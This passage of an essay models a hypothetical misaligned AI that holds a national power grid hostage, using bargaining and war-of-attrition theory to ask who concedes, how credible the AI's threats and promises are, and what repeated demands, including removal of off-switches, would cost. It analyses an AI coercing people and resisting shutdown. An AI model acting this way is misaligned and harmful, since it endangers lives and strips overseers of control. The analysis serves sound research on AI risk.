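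The models only show what follows from a given level of patience. Researchers have also tried to measure the patience of language models, mostly by asking them about money. In *Utility Engineering*, language models chose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 due in one to sixty months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, and such curves tended to fit larger models better than smaller ones. *Utility Engineering* stresses that this kind of discounting gives a lot of weight to the far future, although the value of a reward still falls with every month of delay. The main analysis excluded models without consistent curves.

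Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, compared language models with people on a standard 27-question test. The models' discount rates were below 0.005 and the human rate was about 0.013, a difference the researchers describe as three- to eightfold. In the formula normally used with this test, a reward due in *D* days retains 1 / (1 + *kD*) of its value, where *k* is the discount rate. A reward due in 30 days therefore retains about 72 per cent of its value for the people and at least 87 per cent for the models.

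A modest risk of deletion would cancel that difference. A reward that retains 87 per cent of its value after 30 days, and that the AI has only a 74 per cent chance of being around to collect, is worth 64 per cent, which is less than the human figure. (The people in the test weren't in danger. In an outage, a small risk of death would lower their figure slightly too.)

The patience researchers measure also depends heavily on how they ask. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave a small model a deadline of one to five years, it still chose money due in ten years about half the time, largely because of the order in which the options appeared. Most of the other models they tested also failed, and only the leading commercial ones scored 95 to 100 per cent. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt was future-oriented,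 and models that reasoned correctly about time were future-oriented when choosing for themselves as AI decision makers. By contrast, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that the older GPT-3.5 put the timing of a reward ahead of its size and did not wait for larger sums.

Outsiders can also change a model's patience by altering its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this to the small model while it was producing an answer, and raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. They could also lower the odds. If this worked on a much more capable system, people with access to its internals could make it less patient, though they could presumably turn it off too.

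Human patience is no easier to measure. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) cites an average discount rate for adults of about 0.33 a year, at which a reward due in a year retains 75 per cent of its value. At the human rate in the 27-question test, it would retain 17 per cent. People also seem to be less patient when their health is at stake than when money is, which would make a blackout harder for a society to tolerate.

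The models in these experiments have nothing at stake, since they won't receive the money or have to wait for it. The results are therefore weak evidence about what a misaligned AI would do in a crisis. They do suggest that patience varies between AI systems and doesn't come automatically from running on a computer.

### How much could people make an AI lose?

Some people who expect very capable AI argue that humans would have almost no way to hurt it. Neither side in a negotiation has a reason to accept less than it could get by walking away. If the AI could defeat humanity, it would give up no more for peace than it would lose by fighting. That loss may be very small if the AI runs in so many places that nobody can switch it off. People could threaten to destroy the resources it wants, but they might not be able to destroy enough to matter. Keeping billions of people alive takes a lot of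 land, food and energy. If people needed 5 per cent of all resources and could make the AI lose only 1 per cent, the AI would do better to fight.

Mohseni's more exact condition is that an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if their leverage exceeds the share of resources they need to be that well off. Their leverage is the share of the AI's output that depends on their cooperation plus the share they could destroy if bargaining failed.

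Suppose people need 20 per cent of an AI's output. If the AI would lose 15 per cent without human cooperation, and people could destroy another 10 per cent, their leverage is 25 per cent and there may be room for a deal. If the AI then becomes ten times as productive while the damage people can do stays the same, the 10 per cent shrinks to 1 per cent. Their leverage falls to 16 per cent, which is too little for a deal. Mohseni assumes that leverage shrinks this way as AI improves, and doesn't claim to have proved it.

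The argument is strongest for an AI that no longer needs people or their infrastructure, but the AI in the hostage scenario still needs them, at least for now. Large AI systems run in data centres that can draw hundreds of megawatts and need land, cooling, transformers and usually a grid connection. These data centres are hard to hide and slow to replace. An AI that shuts down a national grid also cuts the normal supply to the data centres connected to it, which then depend on generators whose fuel someone has to deliver.

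How much this helps depends on how much hardware the AI needs and where it is. Some sites have their own power stations, and a system that can run on a few ordinary servers doesn't need a large site. Coordination is also a problem. Mohseni shows that if an AI can get what it needs from any of several similar groups, each group gets no more than it would if bargaining failed. An AI that could run equally well in five countries would lose little if one of them lost power. All five would have to act together to cause it a serious loss.

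The argument that an AI would lose little in an outage also usually assumes that it wants as many resources as it can get, because otherwise it would have little reason to begrudge people their share. But an AI like that would lose a lot from delay. If its resources would have grown by 1 per cent a day, a 30-day suspension leaves it with 26 per cent less than it would otherwise have had on every later date, for as long as the growth continues. An AI with a modest goal and no deadline would lose much less by waiting, but it is less clear why it would take a country's electricity hostage.

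## Does the side that suffers less win a contest of endurance?

In formal models of endurance, the side that suffers less in proportion to its stakes usually has the advantage. People who suffer far more than the AI can still win if the AI thinks they might refuse to concede however much they suffer, or if they have a fair chance of removing it while they wait. All the numbers below for the AI and for people are invented, since nobody has measured them.

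### When is it worth defying a threat?

The simplest model has one decision and no waiting. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a lecture from 1959, describes a victim who can resist or comply and a threatener who can punish or back off. Let complying be worth *a* to the victim, resisting without punishment *b*, and resisting with punishment *c*. If the chance of punishment is *p*, resisting is worth (1 − *p*)*b* + *pc* on average. This is more than *a* as long as

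*p* < (*b* − *a*) / (*b* − *c*).

The right-hand side is the critical risk, the chance of punishment above which the victim does better by complying. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, used the term for how likely an American nuclear attack would have to seem to Soviet leaders before they preferred to strike first. The arithmetic is the same, with striking first in place of complying.

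Suppose that people lose 0 if they defy the AI and go unpunished, and 10 if they suffer the outage. If they would lose 1 by meeting the demand, the critical risk is (0 + 1) / (0 + 10), or 10 per cent. If they would lose 9, it is 90 per cent. If they would lose 12, it is 120 per cent. No probability can be that high, so people do better to resist even if they are certain of punishment.

| Cost of conceding | Critical risk if the outage costs 10 | Critical risk if the outage costs 20 |
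|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 9 | 90% | 45% |
| 12 | none: always resist | 60% |

The same outage can be enough to enforce one demand but not another, so the stakes matter as much as the pain. The AI can respond by threatening a worse punishment, as the last column shows, but for any given punishment, a larger demand requires a more credible threat.

The loss from conceding may also be larger than the demand itself. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions signalling effects on others, who may learn that threats work. If granting a demand that means a loss of 1 would bring four more like it, the total loss is 5 and the critical risk is 50 per cent.

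Carlson and Dacey (2008), in *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes*, found that very small changes in the model's values can determine whether a player makes a threat. Their players follow prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, but Ellsberg's simpler formula is also sensitive to small changes. If defiance without punishment is worth −0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because the crisis has already done some damage, the critical risk for the smallest demand drops from 10 to about 5 per cent.

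The AI also has a critical risk. Suppose dropping the demand is worth 0 to it, winning is worth 10, and deletion is worth −90. It should then press on only if the chance of deletion is below 10 / 100, or 10 per cent. If deletion were no worse for it than dropping the demand, its critical risk would be 100 per cent, and it would press on unless failure was certain.

### The case for the more patient side

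Ellsberg's victim chooses once, but a government in a blackout can make counter-offers. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Both sides do better if the threatener never carries out the threat, and they bargain over how much the victim concedes.

The best formal argument for the AI comes from the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model. Two sides take turns proposing how to divide something worth 1, and each refusal delays agreement by a day. The AI's daily discount factor is δ₁ and the people's is δ₂.

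Let *x* be the AI's share when it makes the proposal, and *y* the people's share when they make it. The AI has to offer people just enough that they wouldn't rather wait a day and propose something themselves, which is δ₂*y*. It keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − δ₂*y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − δ₁*x*. Putting the second equation into the first gives

*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If the AI's daily discount factor is 0.999 and the people's is 0.95, an AI that proposes first gets 0.05 / 0.05095, or about 98 per cent of the value being divided. It would also get about 98 per cent if people proposed first. The AI's share is so large because each day of delay reduces the value by 5 per cent for people and only 0.1 per cent for the AI, a ratio of 50 to 1. If both sides had a discount factor of 0.95, the first proposer would get 51 per cent.

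Rubinstein's basic model gives neither side a way to remove the other. Suppose people have a daily chance *p* of deleting the AI, and keep everything if they succeed. The same steps now give the AI

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂(1 − *p*)²).

A 1 per cent daily chance of deletion lowers the AI's share from 98 to about 72 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance lowers it to about 35 per cent. The AI is as patient as before, but people now have more reason to wait because it could be deleted on any given day.

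In the basic model, the two sides also agree on the first day, so nobody sits through an outage. For that to happen, they must know each other's patience, trust that the deal will hold, and be able to divide what they are disputing into shares of any size. A government can't easily hand over 98 per cent of its authority to launch missiles. If the demand is all or nothing, the outcome depends on which side gives up first.

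### Waiting for the other side to quit

Economists call a contest of endurance a war of attrition. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and others have since applied it to strikes, price wars and armed conflicts. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin, 2004) sets out the standard version, in which two players want the same prize, each suffers losses every day the contest lasts, and the first to quit gives up the prize.

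Only the ratio of a side's daily cost to its prize matters. Levin notes that doubling both a side's prize and its daily cost makes it no stronger. Let this ratio, λ, be 0.01 for the AI and 0.05 for people. Each day of outage, the AI then loses 1 per cent of what it would gain by winning, and people lose 5 per cent of what they would save by not conceding.

An equilibrium is a pair of plans that neither side would gain by changing on its own. This game has one equilibrium in which people concede at once because they expect the AI to wait forever, and another in which the AI concedes at once because it expects the same of people. In both, the side that plans to wait forever never has to do so because the other side quits first, so the side that would suffer more from waiting can still win.

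In a third equilibrium, both sides quit at random. People will be undecided between staying and quitting only if the gain they expect from one more day equals its cost. The day costs them 5 per cent of the prize, so the AI must have a 5 per cent chance of quitting that day. The AI pays only 1 per cent, so people must quit with a chance of 1 per cent. Each side quits at a rate equal to the other's λ, and the probability that the AI goes first is

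0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01) = 5/6.

The people suffer five times as much as the AI relative to the prize, but they win five times out of six. The contest lasts about 17 days on average, and each day does them harm worth 5% of the prize, so their total harm averages about five-sixths of the prize. They have a five-sixths chance of winning it, so on average they gain nothing. The AI suffers harm worth about one-sixth of its prize and has a one-sixth chance of winning, so on average it gains nothing either.

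Levin calls this kind of result "a bit odd". In his example, a player who values the prize at 5 beats one who values it at 10 two times out of three. This happens because each side's rate of quitting depends on how much the other side loses by waiting. People lose a lot by waiting, so they'll stay only if the AI is quite likely to quit. The AI loses little, so it will stay even if people hardly ever quit. The model doesn't explain why the AI would quit as often as this requires.

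Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, showed that there can also be a continuum of mixtures of these equilibria, in which one side (but never both) may concede at the start with some probability before the random quitting begins. If people concede at the start half the time, their overall chance of winning is half of 5/6, or 42 per cent. The basic model doesn't predict who wins on its own, because changing the opening probability for one side or the other can produce any chance of a human victory from 0 to 100 per cent.

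Levin shows that there is no equilibrium in which both sides fight until a fixed date and one of them then quits for certain. Suppose everyone knows that people's supplies will run out on day 60 and that they will then have to concede. The AI would lose the equivalent of only 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 of its prize by waiting that long, so it would wait. People would therefore do better to concede on day 1 than to suffer for 60 days first. Likewise, if everyone knows that the AI's generators will run dry on day 15 and that it will then have to give up, people would lose the equivalent of only 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 of their prize by outlasting it, so the AI should concede at once. Both sides therefore have a reason to hide how long they can last.

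### Why theorists usually pick the stronger side

Many economists find the 5/6 result hard to accept. In *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, Gieczewski (2023) calls it "an implausible prediction" and argues that focusing on the random-quitting equilibrium makes sense only when the two sides are evenly matched. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson argued in 1989 that the weaker player should concede immediately, which would mean that people concede, since they are the weaker player with the numbers above.

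To justify this, theorists change the game slightly and see which equilibrium remains. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, attributes the problem to the fact that a side loses nothing by threatening to wait forever. He changes this in three ways. In the first, each side has a small chance of being unable to quit, so a side that plans to wait forever might actually have to. In the second, the winner's losses depend partly on how long it had planned to wait. In the third, the contest has a distant time limit. Each change leaves a single equilibrium, and as the change becomes very small, the side that looks weaker nearly always quits at once.

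Gieczewski gets a similar result with a model in which a publicly known condition changes unpredictably, raising one side's costs as it lowers the other's. In the only equilibrium, each side quits when conditions become bad enough for it, and between those two points both prefer to keep fighting. If conditions change extremely slowly, the side with the lower ratio of cost to prize wins immediately.

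These arguments favour the side with the lower λ, which need not be the side that suffers less. If the demand mattered ten times as much to people, their λ would fall from 0.05 to 0.005, and the arguments would then favour them even though they would suffer just as much from the outage.

### Players that never concede

The most influential way to choose between the equilibria is to allow for a never-concede type, a player that won't concede however much it loses. Each side only has to think the other might be this type, because an ordinary player can then gain by imitating it for a while.

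Suppose first that each side has a 5 per cent chance of being a never-concede type. After the opening moment, the ordinary types quit at random at the same rates as before, 5 per cent a day for the AI and 1 per cent for people. Each day that a side stays, the other becomes more convinced that it will never concede. At these rates, all the ordinary AI types would be gone after

−ln(0.05) / 0.05 ≈ 60 days,

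and all the ordinary human types after

−ln(0.05) / 0.01 ≈ 300 days.

In equilibrium, these two dates have to coincide. Once one side has certainly become a never-concede type, an ordinary opponent has no reason to stay a moment longer. People are 240 days behind, and they can catch up only if many of the ordinary types concede at the very start. Writing *z* for the chance of being a never-concede type, Levin's formula for the probability that people concede at once is

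1 − *z*(people) × *z*(AI)^(−λ(AI)/λ(people)).

The exponent is −0.01 / 0.05 = −0.2, and 0.05^(−0.2) is about 1.82. The probability that people concede at the start is therefore 1 − 0.05 × 1.82, or about 91 per cent. If they don't, only 9.1 per cent of possible societies remain in the contest. Societies that never concede make up 5 of those 9.1 points, so the AI raises its estimate that it faces one from 5 to 55 per cent.

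If people have a 50 per cent chance of being a type that never concedes, and the AI's chance is still 5 per cent, the probability that people concede at once is 1 − 0.5 × 1.82, or about 9 per cent. This probability reaches zero when people's chance of being that type is 0.05^0.2, or about 55 per cent. Above that, the two sides swap places in the formula, and the AI may concede at once instead. If people's chance is 70 per cent, the AI concedes at once with probability 1 − 0.05 × 0.7^(−5), or about 70 per cent.

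A side that stays in after the opening move may still win later. In the first case, 9.1 per cent of societies stay in, and the AI then quits before they do about 81 per cent of the time, so people win about 7 per cent of contests overall. The table gives the results for an AI with a 5 per cent chance of never conceding.

| Chance that people never concede | Who may concede at once | People win | AI wins | Neither ever concedes |
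|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | People, 91% | 7% | 92% | 0.25% |
| 33% | People, 39% | 49% | 49% | 1.7% |
| 50% | People, 9% | 74% | 24% | 2.5% |
| 70% | AI, 70% | 92% | 4% | 3.5% |

The contest is about even when there is a one in three chance that the human side will never concede. That is a lot of stubbornness to expect from a whole society, although holding out also harms the AI much less. Some people do refuse certain trades at any price, but nobody knows how likely a government is to do so. The last column shows that if both sides are stubborn, the power can stay off indefinitely.

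The AI benefits from looking stubborn too. If its chance of being a never-concede type were 50 per cent instead of 5, people would need about an 87 per cent chance of being one to avoid being the side that may concede at once. Gieczewski notes that if one player might be a never-concede type, however unlikely, and the other certainly is not, the second must surrender immediately. An AI that people knew to be perfectly calculating would therefore have to surrender immediately if there were any chance that people would never concede.

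As an AI's loss from waiting approaches zero, so do its λ and the exponent in the formula, and the probability that people concede at once approaches 1 − *z*(people). In the limit, every society that would ever concede does so immediately. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a society would never concede, the AI gets its way at once half the time, up from 9 per cent when it lost 1 per cent of its prize for each day of waiting. This is close to what people mean when they say the AI has the upper hand, though it still gains nothing from societies that never concede.

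### When costs change

In Levin's model, each player's daily loss stays constant, but in a long outage most of the deaths come late. Suppose that people and the AI each lose 1 per cent of the prize's value on the first day without power, and that the daily loss then rises by 0.2 percentage points a day for people but stays the same for the AI. If each side has a 5 per cent chance of being a type that never concedes, an AI that is not of this type will have conceded by about day 50. People concede at a rate of only 1 per cent a day throughout, so for their ordinary types to have conceded by the same day, they have to concede at the very start with a probability of about 92 per cent.

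If the costs had stayed equal, neither side would have conceded at the start. People concede here almost entirely because of what they expect to suffer in the following weeks, so anything that makes those weeks less deadly, such as a credible plan to bring in fuel and water, would strengthen their position from the first day.

Costs may also change unexpectedly if the weather turns, engineers reconnect a region, or the AI loses a data centre. In Gieczewski's model, this uncertainty keeps both sides fighting because each hopes events will move its way, not because it wants to prove how stubborn it is. The model requires that good or bad fortune tends to persist, and that conditions can become so good for one side that it would rather continue than quit, or so bad that it has to give up.

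In the same model, a side can give away part of the prize and fight on for the rest. This helps only if it weakens the opponent's reason to fight more than it weakens the conceding side's. A partial concession never helps if the prize is a pot of money that both sides value equally, but it can help if they value different parts of the prize. If an AI wanted to preserve its files and control a power company, a government might grant the first, losing little, and leave the AI with less reason to endure an outage for the second. This could backfire if the AI took the offer as a sign of weakness, a danger Gieczewski sees in models where a player may be a type that never concedes.

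The victims may also be in a war of attrition with each other. Suppose the AI cuts the power to three countries and promises to restore it everywhere as soon as any one of them pays. Each government would like another to pay, so each has a reason to wait. Levin gives a similar example of penguins at the water's edge, each waiting for another to jump in and reveal whether there are sharks. In his symmetric equilibrium, a country with given stakes waits twice as long when there are three countries as when there are two. But with three countries, it's also more likely that one of them cares little and pays early. If stakes are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, these two effects cancel, and the average wait for the first payment is the same with three countries as with two.

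### When only one side can lose outright

People can look for the AI rather than just wait. *One-Sided Games in a War of Attrition* (Asako, 2015) studies a contest in which only one player can defeat the other. Its main example is a state fighting a terrorist group. Here the people are in the state's position, assuming that a society suffers terribly in an outage but survives.

If the daily chance of defeating the vulnerable side is greater than the other side's λ, the other side expects to gain more by waiting than it loses. With the numbers above, people would be willing to hold out for as long as it took if their daily chance of removing the AI were more than 5 per cent. The AI would know this and concede at once, however little it was losing each day, and there is no other equilibrium.

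If the daily chance of removing the AI is below 5 per cent, all the old equilibria come back, including the odd one with random quitting. In that equilibrium, people win with probability 5/8 when they have a 2 per cent daily chance of removing the AI, down from 5/6 when they couldn't remove it at all. This even stranger result is another good reason not to trust that equilibrium.

Asako's more interesting case is the one in which people don't know how hard the AI is to find. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that it's poorly hidden, with a daily risk of removal of 10 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that it's well hidden, with a daily risk of 1 per cent. At first the average risk is 8.2 per cent, so searching is worth the cost. Each day without success makes it more likely that the AI is well hidden. The average falls to 5 per cent after

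ln((0.8 / 0.2) × (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.05 − 0.01)) / (0.10 − 0.01) ≈ 18 days,

and in one equilibrium people then concede. By that time, they have a 70 per cent chance of having already found and removed the AI. If the two possibilities had been equally likely at the start, people would have held out for only two and a half days.

The side that can never be defeated may still give in because it loses hope of a quick victory. Asako also finds that it may give in sooner if the other side's costs are higher. People would expect an AI with a lot to lose to quit early if it were easy to find, so when it stays, they conclude that it's probably well hidden. In this model, making the outage more painful for the AI could therefore shorten the people's own resistance.

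Asako's model differs from the hostage scenario in two ways. The model's winner collects the whole prize after defeating its opponent, but removing the AI wouldn't restore power if only the AI knew how to restore it. The prize for removing the AI would then be smaller, and people would need a better chance of success to justify the search. The model's loser misses out on the prize and suffers harm from the fighting, but a deleted AI would also lose the rest of its future, so it would have more reason to concede than Asako's vulnerable player does.

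### Looking stronger than the other side

So far, each side has known how much the other has at stake. Myatt drops this assumption, so each side knows its own stakes but can only guess at the other's, and the side that seems weaker may actually care more. In his 2005 paper, the side that looks weaker still almost always quits at once if his changes to the game are small enough. With larger changes, it quits quickly but not instantly, and the two sides fight if they look nearly equal.

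Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, reaches the same conclusion for a contest with a deadline. Looking strong in this sense depends more on the chance of having extremely high stakes than on the average stakes. Greater uncertainty about a player therefore tends to make that player stronger. This might favour a misaligned AI, because people would have little idea how much it wanted what it was demanding. The AI could have read a great deal about how governments behave, but a new government facing an unprecedented demand might also be hard to predict.

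The result gives both sides a reason to try to appear determined, whatever they really feel. It also fits badly with the long strikes and sieges that the war-of-attrition model was meant to explain. Myatt himself argues that the model cannot explain long delays on its own. Something else must keep people in such contests, perhaps changing fortunes of the kind that Gieczewski describes.

Even the claim that never-concede types lead to a single prediction is now in dispute. In *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) argue that when stakes are private, these types lead to a single prediction only if there is an upper limit on how high a side's stakes could be. Otherwise many equilibria remain. In one of their examples without a limit, one side waits nine times as long as an opponent with the same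 stakes. The same example has another equilibrium with the roles reversed, and one for every other ratio. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with Myatt's, which they describe as giving a unique equilibrium for general distributions of stakes.

Levin's worked example avoids the problem because its stakes are known. The stakes in a real outage would be unknown, and it's hard to put an upper limit on them for an AI with unfamiliar goals or for a society that fears permanent subjection. If Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero are right, either side could concede early in a contest between the same AI and the same society, depending on which one expects the other to hold out.

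## Would people believe the AI's threat, and its promise to stop?

In the war-of-attrition models, the side that concedes suffers no more, but a real government could not count on that. Before meeting the AI's demand, it would want to believe that the outage would continue if it refused and would end, with no new demand, if it complied. Political scientists call the second belief "assurance". *Coercion and the credibility of assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that most scholars explain successful coercion by credible threats and neglect assurance.

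Weak assurance raises the critical risk. In the earlier example, where the outage costs people 10 and the demand costs them 1, the critical risk is 10 per cent if complying makes them safe. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the AI will keep the power off, or cut it again, after they comply, complying costs 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. It is then better than refusing only if the chance of punishment for refusing is above 40 per cent. If the chance of an outage despite complying is more than 90 per cent, refusing is better even if punishment is certain.

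### Are cheap threats credible?

The AI has already cut the power when it makes its demand, so nobody doubts that it can. People are unsure how long it will keep the power off, and what it would put up with to get its way.

Scholars usually hold that a threat must be costly to be credible. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, explain why. Even a coercer with no intention of fighting gains if the other side gives in, so words alone can't distinguish serious coercers from bluffers. Costs can, because a bluffer won't accept them. Some costs are immediate, such as the expense of moving an army to a border. Others arise only if the coercer backs down, as when voters punish a leader for retreating from a public threat.

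By this reasoning, a coercer that loses little by fighting has trouble convincing others of its resolve. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues this about the United States in her book *Cheap Threats* (2016), which Sechser reviews in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*. Volunteer soldiers, contractors, drones, allies and borrowed money have all made war less of a burden for America. Other countries can therefore infer little from its threats about how much it wants what it is demanding, and weak states defy it. Chamberlain counts 55 per cent of American threats as successes during the Cold War and 25 per cent afterwards.

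Sechser is not persuaded, partly because Chamberlain has only 19 cases. He also doubts three of her Cold War successes, including a nuclear threat to China in 1953 that may never have reached Beijing. If those three were failures, her Cold War success rate drops to 27 per cent. He finds her reasoning odd too, since nobody should doubt a country's willingness to do something that requires almost no sacrifice. Chamberlain answers that leaders such as Saddam Hussein expected America to bomb for a while and then withdraw. Sechser takes this to mean that force still required too much sacrifice, because a long ground war remained costly and America's enemies could tell from its efforts to avoid casualties how much it wanted to avoid one.

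The political scientist Amy Zegart thinks that low costs make threats more credible. In *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, she argues that a costly signal may show that a country is willing to start a fight, but not that it is willing to continue. Drones can hover over a target for up to fourteen hours without endangering a pilot, and voters are more likely to keep supporting a campaign that risks few of their own country's lives, so a threat to keep sending drones is easy to carry out and therefore credible.

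Zegart later surveyed 259 foreign military officers for *Cheap fights, credible threats*, asking them to rate the importance of different considerations on a seven-point scale. She concludes that costly signals are less credible than theorists assume and that drones show resolve in new ways, partly because their users can sustain a long conflict. The officers gave opinions about hypothetical disputes, with nothing at stake. Stanford University's *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* quotes Zegart making a narrower claim, that armed drones are likely to help a state coerce opponents that have none.

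Sterbenz and Trager make a similar distinction. In their model, a coercer is willing to fight if *pv* > *c*, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* the value of what it wants and *c* the cost of fighting. When *c* is low, a small signal is enough to make the threat credible, because carrying it out would clearly be easy. But cheap weapons don't keep *c* low if the opponent can hit back hard. For example, sending drones to threaten a nuclear power doesn't show that a country would accept a nuclear war.

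The same inequality shows that people would learn little by watching an AI wait. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If the outage costs it 1, it should carry on as long as the prize is worth more than 2, so waiting proves only that the prize is worth more than 2. If the outage cost it 8, waiting would prove that the prize was worth more than 16.

Zegart's argument therefore applies to the threat itself. If an AI can wait safely and with little loss, people should expect it to wait. Chamberlain's argument applies to the AI's motives, because its ability to continue is not evidence of how much it wants the demand met. After a month, negotiators still wouldn't know whether the AI would hold out once engineers had found half its servers, or settle for a tenth of what it had asked for.

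Goldstein argues that people may also misjudge the odds of winning, because tests of AI systems don't translate into chances of victory, there has been no earlier war between AI and humanity to learn from, and many people may refuse to believe that an AI can be a serious opponent. This uncertainty also makes bluffing more effective.

In his bargaining model, the AI's threat could be genuine and still fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose fighting would destroy 20 per cent of the value of what is in dispute. If the AI thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, it expects to get 64 per cent of the original value by fighting. If people think they have a 70 per cent chance, they expect to get 56 per cent. Together these come to 120 per cent, so no deal can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

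### What if people hit back at the machines?

A country may respond differently to losing a drone than to losing a pilot, which is a clue to how people might think about attacking an AI's hardware. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether responses differ, using seven teams made up of 28 players with military experience. Each team had thirty minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down a reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost an uncrewed Predator drone. The other three had lost a crewed plane and the four people on board.

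None of the four drone teams proposed military strikes, while all three of the other teams did. Players on the drone teams made jokes, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator." An officer on one of the other teams said that the gloves were off. When Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers, they also chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued.

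Seven games is a very small sample, and all the players were planning for the American side. In a further wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that rivals may be more willing to shoot down drones if they don't expect retaliation. People might likewise attack an AI's servers if they expect no anger in return. But the drone teams could be relaxed about losing a Predator because it was, in one player's words, "a mostly disposable asset". One of an AI's many copies might be disposable too, but the last one wouldn't be. The drone teams also wanted to discourage further attacks, and one threatened strikes if there was another. An AI that felt no anger could still retaliate to deter attacks.

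### Why is the promise harder to believe?

The qualities that make a threat credible can undermine the promise to stop. Sterbenz and Trager expect countries with autonomous weapons to make more threats over minor issues, because they would lose less in a war and so more disputes would be worth fighting over. Likewise, an AI that lost almost nothing by cutting the power would have little reason not to do it again.

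Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto found a related problem in the use of drones against terrorists, in work summarised by the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021). They conclude that drones are good at inflicting losses but coerce poorly, because constant surveillance and low-risk strikes make it harder to communicate a clear threat or an assurance of restraint. Someone with a drone permanently overhead has little reason to think it will leave if he changes his behaviour. Terrorists are hard to coerce because governments seldom offer to leave them alone, so a coercer with one specific demand might do better. In *Can Drones Coerce?* (2026), Grieco and Hutto call for research on other remote technologies.

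Goldstein gives a more general reason why people might distrust an AI's promise. A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer some deal to fighting, but at least one can't trust the other to keep it. In his model, a side's power is its chance of winning a war. If an AI's chance rises from 30 per cent this year to 70 per cent next year, it will then have reason to demand better terms than it accepted this year, and the power to insist on them, even if its promise was sincere.

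Bargaining is harder when an AI's abilities grow suddenly than when they grow gradually. Goldstein cites work by the political scientist James Fearon suggesting that rational opponents can often avoid war by bargaining if power shifts smoothly. If an AI's abilities jump overnight, the weaker side gets no chance to adjust. Goldstein therefore recommends limiting how fast AI systems improve, but governments would need to adopt that policy in advance, so it wouldn't help much during a blackout.

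Some concessions also shift power themselves. Goldstein's examples are giving AI systems the right to improve themselves and removing an off-switch. He compares these to the Golan Heights, which are very hard to bargain over because the high ground gives whoever holds it a military advantage. A government that gives up its off-switch loses its means of punishing the AI for breaking the agreement.

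People can't inspect an AI's motives to decide whether to believe its threat or its promise to stop. Goldstein points out that AI systems learn their strategies in training instead of following plans a designer wrote, so outsiders have little insight into how they will pursue their goals. He treats this mainly as a reason people might misjudge who would win, but it is just as serious a problem for judging whether the AI would keep a promise. People can at least look at a human opponent's past behaviour, but a new AI may have no relevant record.

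Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, notes that people and AI systems would have no third party, such as a court, to enforce their agreements. He adds that economists have found cooperation without a state in many settings, and he cites studies of medieval traders and diamond dealers, among others. But a dealer who cheats can lose the business of all the others, while an AI whose power came from controlling the grid might not need a good reputation.

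The AI would also have trouble trusting people. By restoring the power, it would give up its leverage over a government that had strong reason to hunt it down. It might therefore keep a way to cut the power again, and people who suspected this would trust its promise even less.

### Three demands in a row

Suppose the AI makes three demands, one after another. Each concession makes it stronger, so refusing a later demand does people more harm. If people refuse, they suffer an outage until engineers restore the supply, and the AI then makes no more demands. The numbers are invented.

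| Demand | Cost of granting it | Cost of refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of another data centre | 2 | 10 |
| Control of the power company | 6 | 14 |
| Removal of every off-switch | 15 | 25 |

A government that considers only the current demand grants all three, because granting is a smaller loss than refusing each time. It loses 23 in total, more than twice what it would have lost by refusing at the start.

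A government that looks ahead would reason from the last demand back to the first. It would grant the third demand, because it would lose 15 units by granting it and 25 by refusing. Granting the second would therefore lead to a total loss of 6 + 15 = 21, so the government would refuse the second and lose 14. Granting the first would then lead to a total loss of 2 + 14 = 16, compared with 10 for refusing. The government should refuse the first demand, even if those 10 units stand for thousands of deaths and the demand looks trivial beside them.

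A society can have reason to refuse the first demand without being sure that more are coming. If the chance of a second and third demand is *f*, granting the first costs 2 + 14*f*, which is more than the cost of refusing (10) if *f* is above 57 per cent. Making the first demand smaller doesn't help the AI much. Even if the data centre cost people nothing, they should still refuse if *f* was above 71 per cent.

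However, the example assumes that delay helps the AI. If people could use the delay to store fuel and repair the grid's controls, refusing the second demand might cost only 5. Granting the first and refusing the second would then cost 7, less than refusing at once. The government's choice therefore depends on which side would gain more from a delay. Goldstein's argument about growing AI power suggests that the AI usually would, but over a few weeks a well-organised country might gain more.

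Sechser similarly argues that weak states fight rather than give in, to protect their reputations and discourage further challenges, because a powerful state can't credibly promise to restrain itself.

### Would the AI have a reason to stop?

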